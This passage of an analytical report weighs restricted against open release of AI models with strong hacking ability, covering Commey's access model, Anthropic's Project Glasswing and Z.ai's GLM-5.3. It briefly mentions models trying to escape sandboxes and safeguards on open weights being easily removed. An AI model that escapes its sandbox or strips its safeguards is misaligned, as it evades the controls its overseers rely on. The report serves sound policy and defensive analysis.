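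Commey then adds up how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. His discount rate ρ is 0.35, so access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. A group's expected total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)). Permanent access from the first day would total 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. Under restriction, attackers get 2.09 and defenders 1.90, so attackers lose 0.77 discounted years of access and defenders lose 0.95.

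The formula always rises with λ, so a restriction leaves attackers with more discounted access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. The discount rate changes the size of the gap but not which group is ahead. This comparison covers only access, so a restriction can delay defenders more than attackers and still be worthwhile, for example because it stops many low-skilled attackers or because each month without the capability matters more for attackers.

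### What immediate release adds to each group

Someone deciding today whether to publish a model may care more about the effect on a particular date t, such as six months from now. Commey calls the usefulness of the capability q. If the developer publishes the model and everyone can use it at once, each group gets all of q. If the developer restricts it, a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the group would have found a substitute by then anyway, so release adds only q·e^(−λt).

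With Commey's rates, release at six months adds 0.62q for well-resourced attackers and 0.70q for ordinary defenders. Low-skilled attackers with no other route gain nearly all of q, because their λ is close to zero. Publication only modestly helps an attacker who is good at finding substitutes, but it may determine whether a beginner has the capability at all.

Defenders gain slightly more in this example, which assumes that the capability is equally useful to both sides. Commey's starting values make it slightly more useful to attackers, with q at 1.10 for them and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds 0.68 to attackers and 0.67 to defenders at six months, so attackers gain slightly more. Defenders gain more only when the decision-maker looks more than about seven months ahead. These differences are too small to support much of an argument either way.

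Changing the rates can make a much bigger difference. In one of Commey's examples, attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders have a rate of 1.5. After a year, release adds 0.82q for attackers, nearly four times the 0.22q it adds for defenders. This could happen if the defenders are large banks that can buy a comparable closed model from a rival company and the attackers are criminals whom every provider turns away.

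The opposite extreme is an attacker who already has a substitute, such as a foreign intelligence agency with its own model. Restricting the developer's model does not hinder that agency and may deny defenders a useful tool. Commey concludes that the restriction is justified in this case only if the other misuse it prevents and the risk of irreversible loss outweigh what defenders give up.

Low-skilled attackers are therefore the best reason to keep a safeguard that an expert could bypass. Commey makes a similar point about safeguards on published weights, assuming that sophisticated users can remove them but many casual users won't bother. In his starting example, the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much opportunistic misuse there would have been without them.

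This reason weakens once another company releases a comparable model for download, because beginners almost never find a substitute before then. Rival models' measured lag of a few months in hacking ability is therefore a rough guide to how long the safeguard is most effective against beginners, though many will take longer to notice a new model and learn to use it.

To decide whether to publish, Commey multiplies each group's gain by the harm that one unit of capability causes in attackers' hands or prevents in defenders' hands, then adds a penalty for irreversible losses. Suppose, as an illustration, that a unit causes the same harm in the hands of either group of attackers. With equal usefulness at six months, the attackers' gains add up to 1.62q and the defenders' to 0.70q. Publication would then be worthwhile only if a unit prevented at least 2.3 times as much harm in defenders' hands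 as it caused in attackers' hands. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it must differ between a browser and a vaccine.

### Whether protection arrives in time

Commey also considers what he calls a defender-first window, in which the developer gives its model to chosen defenders before publishing it. He compares this to the custom in software security of giving a company time to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public. In both cases, someone else may discover the same thing before the defenses are ready.

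His condition for a useful head start, which the staged release of GPT-2 did not meet, sets two deadlines for the defenders' protection: the moment when attackers find a substitute and the public release at time τ. Having access to the model, or even having written a fix, is not enough. Commey lets defenders finish at a random time with a rate μ, so their average deployment time is 1/μ. At any moment t before the release, the chance that they finish just then is proportional to μ·e^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λ_S·t). Multiplying these and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ gives the chance of success:

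μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the public release never came. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by the release date.

Suppose a release comes after 0.4 years, a little under five months, which is within the lag that UK AISI measured for hacking ability. If deployment takes six months on average, μ is 2. With λ_S at 0.95, the fraction is 0.68 and the part in brackets is 0.69, so the chance of success is 47%. The table gives results from the same formula for other deployment times and faster attackers. None of the deployment times is measured. Commey assumed 4.8 months as his starting value, and the others are illustrations. One month might describe a browser that updates itself, and two years a factory or a water company.

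| Average time to deploy protection | Attackers average 12.6 months to find a substitute (λ_S = 0.95) | Attackers average 6 months (λ_S = 2) | Attackers find nothing before the release (λ_S = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 85% | 99% |
| 4.8 months | 54% | 46% | 63% |
| 6 months | 47% | 40% | 55% |
| 2 years | 15% | 13% | 18% |

Defenders' deployment speed matters far more here than the attackers' speed. Defenders' chance of success is 5 to 17 percentage points lower when attackers need six months on average than when they find nothing. It is more than 70 points lower when defenders need two years than when they need a month. Slow defenders fail mostly because of the fixed release date, which they would miss whatever the attackers did.

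Commey gives a harsher example, in which defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, and so would an endless one. He warns against judging a head start by its length, because a developer can announce twelve months of exclusive access and still protect almost nobody.

The formula also helps assess Toner's dispute with Hendrycks and his co-authors. Many of Toner's measures speed up deployment. Chip controls, secure weights and identity checks lower λ_S, and a ban on publication pushes τ far into the future. For defenders who need six months on average, halving their deployment time raises the chance of success from 47% to 70%. Never publishing the model raises it only to 68%, because attackers still find substitutes. The two approaches do about equally well, but helping organisations install fixes faster is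 probably cheaper and certainly less intrusive than tracking every advanced chip.

For defenders who need two years, halving the deployment time raises the chance of success only from 15% to 28%. Never publishing the model raises it to 34%, or to 51% if the attackers' rate is also halved. So the case for lasting restriction is strongest where defenders are slow, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe in infrastructure and biology. But these figures assume that λ_S stays constant for years. If the cost of matching a fixed ability keeps falling, as Toner argues, λ_S rises over time and the real chances are lower.

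### What the model assumes

Commey's algebra is simple enough to check by hand, which is useful for a preprint whose author developed the text and code with the help of AI models. The weak point is the inputs, because he chose the rates to illustrate the argument and estimated none of them from data. He lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long well-resourced attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders need to turn access into working protection. The lag UK AISI measured between models' release dates can't stand in for λ_S, which also depends on when a particular attacker notices the new model, can afford to run it and finds it good enough.

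He also assumes that substitutes arrive at a constant rate, so an attacker without one is as likely to find one in the first week of the restriction as in any later week. In practice, comparable open models have tended to appear after several months. As a check, the last column of the table gives the chance of success if attackers have no substitute for 0.4 years and then all get one on the same day. The formula also assumes a constant rate of deployment, which overstates the chances of slow defenders. A company replacing a control system is very unlikely to finish in the first month, but the formula gives it a 4% chance.

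Another assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. This fails when a single open-weight model is released, since both can download it on the same day. They then differ in how fast they can put it to use. Commey tested this by adding a delay between publication and effective use that differed between the two groups. With his starting values, immediate release with safeguards beat a defender-first window only when defenders put the published model to use sooner than well-resourced attackers did.

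In Commey's model, a substitute is also either adequate or not, though real substitutes are often adequate for only part of a task. Kimi K3, which on average got about halfway through a simulated network attack, can substitute for a closed model in finding a way around a network but rarely in taking it over. Commey accounts for this only by considering one specified capability at a time, so a restriction could already have failed against simple fraud while still working against a long intrusion.

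The head-start formula leaves out several things that would lower the chance of success, such as fixes that don't work and chosen defenders who leak the model. Commey also understates the head start's value by ignoring any substitute that defenders outside the chosen group find during the window. And the formula describes only one typical deployment. If a thousand organisations each needed six months on average, an average of about 470 would be protected in time, and the harm would depend on which ones were protected.

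### Four policies, each best somewhere

Commey combines all of these effects into a single social welfare score and compares four policies: continuing controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. With his starting values, the defender-first window scores slightly higher than immediate publication with safeguards, and controlled access comes third. The highest-scoring window lasts 1.72 years, but he cautions against reading that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

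He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen assumptions. Publication with safeguards scored best in 44% of them, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publication with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages are the share of combinations in which each policy scored best, not the probability that it is right, and they depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions. Controlled access scored best in 8% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32% when he widened them, almost level with publication with safeguards at 33%.

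The effect of each assumption on the results is more informative than the totals. Controlled access came out ahead in only 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38% of those with the most. It came out ahead in 25% of the cases in which attackers were slowest to find substitutes and 13% of those in which they were fastest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the ordinary benefits of openness, such as privacy, competition and the ability to inspect a model, increased. These benefits mattered less than misuse but more than the attackers' speed. People who are sure that restriction or openness is right have usually assumed an answer to how much opportunistic misuse there would be or how valuable open access is.

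Developers are also badly placed to judge the matter. As Commey points out, controlled access protects a company's subscription income, its usage data and its customers' dependence on it, whether or not defenders gain time. A company that publishes its weights may have the opposite bias, because it can win users and weaken a competitor while other people bear the harm from misuse. Either kind of company can be honest and still misjudge the right delay in its own favour.

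Commey therefore wants a defender-first release tied to specific results, such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that couldn't install the fixes alone. For a scheme like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, that would mean recording who received the model, how long each recipient took to put protection in place, and when attackers could first have used something comparable. Without such records, he argues, nobody can tell whether privileged access gave defenders a real head start or protected no one.

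## Project Glasswing and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It declined to sell the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that write or maintain widely used software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic has since published enough figures for outsiders to follow part of the work from discovery to repair.

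The twelve launch partners were Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers.

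According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to the people who could fix them). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user account. Maintainers had fixed these examples by the time of the announcement, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that nobody had yet addressed 99% of the model's findings.

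Anthropic wanted defenders to start early because it expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, and some of them might be less careful about who used it. It also had no safeguard it trusted for a public release, and in May it said no company had yet built one strong enough.

In April Anthropic said only that such capabilities would spread before long. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come close to Mythos Preview on UK AISI's simulated attacks, but it was a closed model, so it was not the kind of release that most worried Anthropic.

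### How Mozilla repaired Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, controls its own code and has its own security engineers, so it could fix a newly discovered flaw and release the patch without waiting for anyone else.

Mozilla's engineers had tried older models, such as GPT-4, on high-risk code, but the models raised too many false alarms to be useful. In February 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla a set of flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and Mozilla fixed 22 of them in Firefox 148. Its engineers then built a harness, which is software that directs the model and gives it tools. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how it works. The harness points the model at one file, tells it that the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it. The model can run the test, so it can discard suspected bugs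 that it fails to reproduce. Many copies of the model work at once on different files. Engineers then remove duplicates, judge severity, and write, review, test and ship the fixes.

When Mozilla got an early version of Mythos Preview, it ran the model in this harness. Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 flaws the model found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary actions such as visiting a web page could trigger them, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The other 152 came from outside reports, from the same harness with Mythos Preview or other models, and from older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. More than 100 people contributed code.

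Anthropic has pointed out that the 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview are over ten times the number found with Opus 4.6. That comparison overstates the new model's contribution, because Mozilla also improved its harness between the two scans and credits the better results to both the model and the harness. Mozilla found what it called an impressive number of flaws by running Opus 4.6 in the new harness, but it did not publish a count, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 271 the older, publicly available model would have caught.

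The number of bugs also overstates the number of ways into a user's computer. Firefox runs each website's code inside a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage, so an attacker usually has to chain several flaws together. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity based on how it crashes the program, assuming that any such bug might be exploitable, and generally doesn't build an attack to check. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried one known way out of the sandbox and failed, because Mozilla had blocked that whole approach in an earlier redesign. Mozilla did that redesign without Mythos, and it works against any attacker using any model.

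The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen no bug an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The model increased the number of bugs a team could find in a few weeks. The figures are Mozilla's own, not Anthropic's, and Mozilla made 12 of the bug reports public early so that others could judge their quality. Firefox installs updates by default, so getting the fixes to users was mostly automatic, but Mozilla did not say how many people were running version 150 by any date. It normally hides the details of a fixed bug for several months to protect people who update late, because attackers can study a published fix to work out the flaw.

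### From candidate to fix in open-source software

Few open-source projects have a staff like Mozilla's. Anthropic searched for flaws in open-source software itself, but the projects' maintainers had to fix them. It used Claude to scan more than 1,000 projects and list candidate flaws. Six security firms engaged by Anthropic tried to reproduce the candidates, rejected the false ones and rated the rest. The firms or Anthropic then privately told each project's maintainer, who by custom had 90 days before Anthropic published the details. Anthropic counted a flaw as patched once the maintainer released a fix.

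Anthropic (2026) published the following totals on 2 November, nearly seven months after the launch. They cover all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview. The percentages are calculated from the totals.

| Stage | Flaws | Share of candidates | Who made the count or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | 100% | Claude |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 17% | Firms engaged by Anthropic |
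| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16% | Firms engaged by Anthropic |
| Reported to the maintainer | 5,087 | 13% | Anthropic |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 10% | Anthropic |
| Fixed in the project's own code | 629 | 1.7% | Anthropic |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody |

The 1.7% figure is a harsh measure because no person has looked at most of the candidates, and some are certainly wrong. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed, which was 12%. That figure is also imperfect, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside firm's review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

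The share of reported flaws that have been fixed has risen since May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, copied the figures for 22 May, when 97 of 1,596 reported flaws had been fixed, or 6%. But the number of reported flaws still waiting for a fix rose from about 1,500 in May to about 4,460 in November. Maintainers fixed a little under 100 a month over that period. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

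Anthropic acknowledged the problem in May, saying that finding flaws had become much easier and that the limit was now how fast people could check, report and repair them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to write fixes. Anthropic also said the count was low because most of the 90-day periods had not expired and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Those periods should have expired by November, which accounts for some of the increase, but about seven in eight reported flaws were still open.

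Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to fix on average. That average can only include fixed bugs, and at the time maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 such bugs that Anthropic had reported. The other 455 would presumably take longer to fix.

### What outsiders could check

Most of these figures come from Anthropic. The closest thing to an outside audit is by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. He compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger of individual findings. In September, he counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic reported 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Garrity's November count was 217, about 0.6% of all candidates, compared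 with Anthropic's 629.

Timing probably explains part of the difference, because Anthropic reveals the details of a finding only when its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after a fix. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and had not reviewed it enough. The higher number is Anthropic's own claim, and Garrity's lower count isn't fully independent either, because it relies on entries that Anthropic wrote.

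The ledger's 7,349 entries also included 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the November totals were lower than October's because Anthropic had stopped counting reports that turned out to be duplicates. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but maintainers had already received the duplicate reports.

Claude is also weak at judging severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The firms that Anthropic engaged had already found a similar gap by May. Of the serious-looking findings they reviewed, they judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be as serious as Claude had thought. Garrity suggested that a better prompt, written by a specialist, might narrow the gap.

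Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer tool built into a great deal of other software. In November he said he had received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities. That confirmation rate is far below the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic lists as real, though Anthropic's figure also includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. One project can't establish the overall rate, but each false report takes time that maintainers could spend on real ones.

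Some of the findings were redundant. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. VulnCheck noted an earlier case in which the security firm AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlap is to be expected when thousands of findings wait in a queue while other people search the same code.

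### The partners' own code

The open-source figures leave out most of what Glasswing found. In May, after about a month and a half, Anthropic said that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. By October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* had reported that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. More than 33,000 of the flaws found under the programme were rated high or critical.

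These figures come from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Anthropic added up results that the partners had verified themselves, and no outsider has checked them. More importantly, Anthropic has not published how many of the 129,000 the partners fixed. The share is probably much larger than in open source, because a company repairing its own code doesn't have to persuade a volunteer. Anthropic's experience with Claude Security, a commercial product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, supports this. Using the publicly available Opus 4.7, it helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

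Microsoft's releases show some of the partners' repairs. Its monthly batch of fixes covered nearly 1,000 flaws in September, about ten times the usual number, and more than 1,400 in October. Microsoft credited AI bug hunting in general, so it is unclear how many of these fixes came from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI looked at published flaws from 21 large organisations and thought easier discovery almost certainly explained some, though not necessarily all, of the recent rise.

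### The last step

A fix to a project's code protects users only once it is installed on the machines that run the software. Anthropic notes on its dashboard that patches may not be widely installed, and neither Anthropic nor its partners have measured how many are.

A Linux flaw from the autumn shows how long a fix can take to reach users. Xinyang Ge at Anthropic reported a bug in the way the Linux kernel sets up internet connections that could let an attacker take over certain servers without logging in. Claude wrote a working attack. The kernel's developers released a fix in mid-October, but Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for users, still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, counted about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, and he had already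 seen scanning that looked like a search for this flaw. There had been no mass attack by early November, and administrators could protect their servers with a firewall rule. Anthropic's dashboard would nonetheless count such a flaw as fixed from mid-October.

Large batches of fixes make this step harder. An administrator who must test 1,400 Microsoft updates in a month will install some of them late. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI faster than defenders can patch.

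Few of the flaws matter much to attackers, however. Hackaday reported that, of more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft had published, attackers were known to have exploited 26 that year. Garrity takes the lack of attacks on the flaws Glasswing found as a sign that the programme found little of importance. It could also mean that defenders fixed the dangerous flaws in time. To find out which, someone would have to check whether attackers later exploited the flaws that were still unfixed when comparable models became available.

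### Who had access and who did not

Glasswing's first members were mostly large and mostly American. All twelve launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic said in June that its first group had underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them suppliers whose software other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that for most of these members, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people.

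Choosing members this way gets the most protection from a small number of members. A hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, even if the hospital has no access to Mythos Preview. But it gets no help with specialised software that only a few hundred hospitals use, because a flaw there would never affect 100 million people. Nor does a small country's tax system get help, or a software library maintained by one volunteer. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. With about 200 members, Glasswing had reached at most 0.2 per cent of them.

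Maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme for open-source developers. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider, three-tier scheme of vetted access. Maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the most basic tier. Only organisations can apply for the tier that allows simulated attacks, which excludes independent researchers who do that work. Anthropic and the US government together vet members of the least restricted tier, which is for organisations testing systems such as power grids.

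People outside the programme could still use Opus 4.7 and later public models, which can find many flaws, though fewer of the most complex ones. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards that send risky requests to an older model. Excluded defenders therefore lost only the advantage of Mythos Preview over the best model they could use, and those with the staff to act on more findings lost the most.

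Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic accidentally published a draft of the announcement about two weeks before the launch, through a badly configured website system. The draft revealed the model's existence and capabilities but did not expose the model itself. Platformer also pointed out that the launch gave thieves a stronger reason to try to steal the model's weights. Every new member adds people and computers through which access could leak, so Anthropic required the June group to meet security standards first.

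### Six months to prepare

Alex Stamos, who led security at Yahoo and Facebook and now works at the security company Corridor, told Platformer in April that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". He thought defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. After that, he said, every ransomware gang could find flaws and turn them into weapons at very little cost, without leaving evidence for the police.

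Stamos's six-month estimate was reasonable and fits the lags that UK AISI and Epoch AI later measured for hacking ability. He was less accurate in treating finding a flaw and building a working attack from it as one step. Open models were weaker at building working attacks, so defenders may have had somewhat longer than six months against the attacks that worried him most.

The harder objection is that six months was too short for maintainers to make the repairs. If they fix 100 flaws a month while thousands wait, even a longer delay would protect open-source software only slowly, and keeping the model private doesn't make volunteers work faster. Stamos could answer that without the delay, maintainers would have faced the same backlog with attackers already searching for those flaws. That is a fair answer for flaws that have since been fixed, but for the rest the delay only postponed the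 danger.

The value of a fix also depends on how many other flaws remain. Stamos described an optimistic case, in which software has a huge but finite pool of flaws that defenders can work through, and a pessimistic one, in which each new model finds kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. In April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, took the optimistic view, saying that defenders could "finally find them all". The evidence from Linux is less encouraging. In mid-October, half a year after Mythos Preview had searched the kernel, OpenAI ran an unreleased model over it and found 2,300 candidate bugs. It reproduced 1,700 and built 948 working attacks, at about $1,279 each, that turn limited access to a computer into full control. Fixing one of these bugs does little to stop an attacker who can use any of the others. Models have also kept improving. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2,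 released in November, was better at finding flaws, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

The optimistic case could still hold, since a large pool of flaws can be finite and OpenAI said it was reporting what it found. But a project gets most of the benefit only when it has fixed nearly all the flaws that attackers could find. Firefox, with more than 100 people at work and hundreds of fixes in a month, is much closer to that than a library whose only maintainer has fixed two.

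### The Stimson Center's objection

*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (June 2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington foreign policy institute, argues that restricting access does more harm than good over the long run. It accepts an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind, almost the same as Stamos's figure, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If everyone will have a model like Mythos within a year, trying to keep it from them takes money and political attention away from patching and better defences. Restrictions also concentrate control of a powerful technology in a few companies and US agencies. Poorer countries depend more on open models because they are cheaper and easier to adapt, and foreign governments that see Washington can cut off access at will have good reason to choose Chinese models.

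The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. It mainly objects to making restriction a habit, so its criticism applies less to Glasswing than its article's title suggests. Anthropic spent the restricted period on the kind of work the center recommends, paying firms to check flaws and helping companies fix them. The center also criticizes the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American infrastructure. That cut would be seven times the value of Glasswing's credits, but nothing suggests that Glasswing caused it.

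The argument about power is harder to answer. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Platformer, observed that a private company now held powerful attacks against almost every well-known piece of software. By November, Anthropic held nearly 33,000 candidate flaws that it had not reported to anyone. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, which lets outsiders later confirm what it knew and when. But the ledger covers only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings, and a fingerprint doesn't prevent anyone from using or stealing the flaw behind it. Reporting all the flaws at once would shrink the stockpile but overwhelm the maintainers who have to sort the real flaws from the false ones. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this work, which would be better than leaving it with the company that sells the model.

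Funding the people who write the fixes would help on either view. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as it donated to open-source groups, although credits can also pay for writing patches. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and sort the results themselves. This gives them more control over when reports arrive, but Garrity complained that it also shifts the checking to the volunteers Glasswing had promised to help.

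## The open-weight model GLM-5.3 and the attacks of autumn 2026

Project Glasswing's members had an advantage over attackers only until somebody published a comparable model that anyone could download. Z.ai came close to doing that when it released GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026. In October, security teams faced a run of critical flaws and large break-ins that people soon called Black October. Little evidence connects the release to these events, although the timing suggests a link.

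### Two weeks without the weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and withheld the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model also became much better at attacking those flaws, which Z.ai had not planned. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on real flaws, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Z.ai wrote on the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" in the later stages of training.

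The weights probably came out on 28 August. On 18 August, ChinaTechNews reposted a WIRED article, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), which still described a limited release to trusted partners. By 17 September, CAISI was calling GLM-5.3 a released model. The open release therefore came between 133 and 163 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule, the gap was 143 days, a little under five months.

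Z.ai said it would use the delay to test the model and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that these controls included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. But Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it could not control how people changed or used the weights after release. Once the weights were public, testers found the model's safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

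The delay did not cover the whole model family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that while the large model's weights were still due, Z.ai had already published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. Anthropic's researchers later used Flash to build a working attack on Chrome.

Two weeks is also very little time for repairs. If attackers have no substitute during the delay, Commey's formula gives defenders who need a month on average to install protection a 37% chance of finishing within two weeks, and those who need six months a 7% chance. The slower group would have a 54% chance of finishing within Glasswing's 143 days.

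Z.ai did offer defenders a service that would outlast the delay. OpenVuln uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and Z.ai invited the maintainers of open-source projects to use it. Z.ai claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel. But it published that total on the day the delay began, so the total is not evidence of what anyone fixed during those two weeks.

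Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. This was a fair criticism of Glasswing, which had reached about 200 organisations. The argument supports publishing the model better than it supports the two-week delay, which kept the weights from the same small teams.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

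CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking released so far. By combining its hacking benchmarks into one measure, CAISI estimated that the model was about four months behind the American frontier, which included models available only to vetted users. In October, Epoch AI used its hacking index to estimate the lag at 6 to 7 months.

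Anthropic's own tests followed on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote that the comparable models Glasswing was meant to get ahead of "have now arrived". They ran ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws from Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. If the two models were equally good and the attempts independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time.

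This was a large advance for open models, since Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice by exploiting these flaws in July. The 12% success rate is lower than the 54.4% Z.ai reported on the same benchmark because Anthropic counted only complete attacks, while Z.ai gave credit for partial progress.

The other benchmark was Anthropic's own. It measured how often a model achieved a full control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides which instructions a program runs next, on 100 randomly chosen tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reported that GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, and the open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no successes. The difference between four and six successes is too small to show which of the two leading models is better. The result mainly shows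 that GLM-5.3 could sometimes do something earlier open models could not.

Anthropic also had researchers work with the model on software in current use. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked on a browser's JavaScript engine for about a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. In another, Flash used public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, to combine them into an attack on a computer with an ARM processor. That took 20 minutes of a person's time, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions show what an expert can get from the model, but not how often a beginner would succeed with it.

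Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells closed models, Z.ai's open ones are cheaper rivals, and it was considering a public sale of its shares when it published the tests. It also wanted governments to test capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and a dangerous rival makes its restriction of Mythos Preview look wise. But Anthropic would also gain by showing that Mythos was far ahead, and it reported a near tie. It said its findings broadly matched CAISI's. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found, on 30 October, that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

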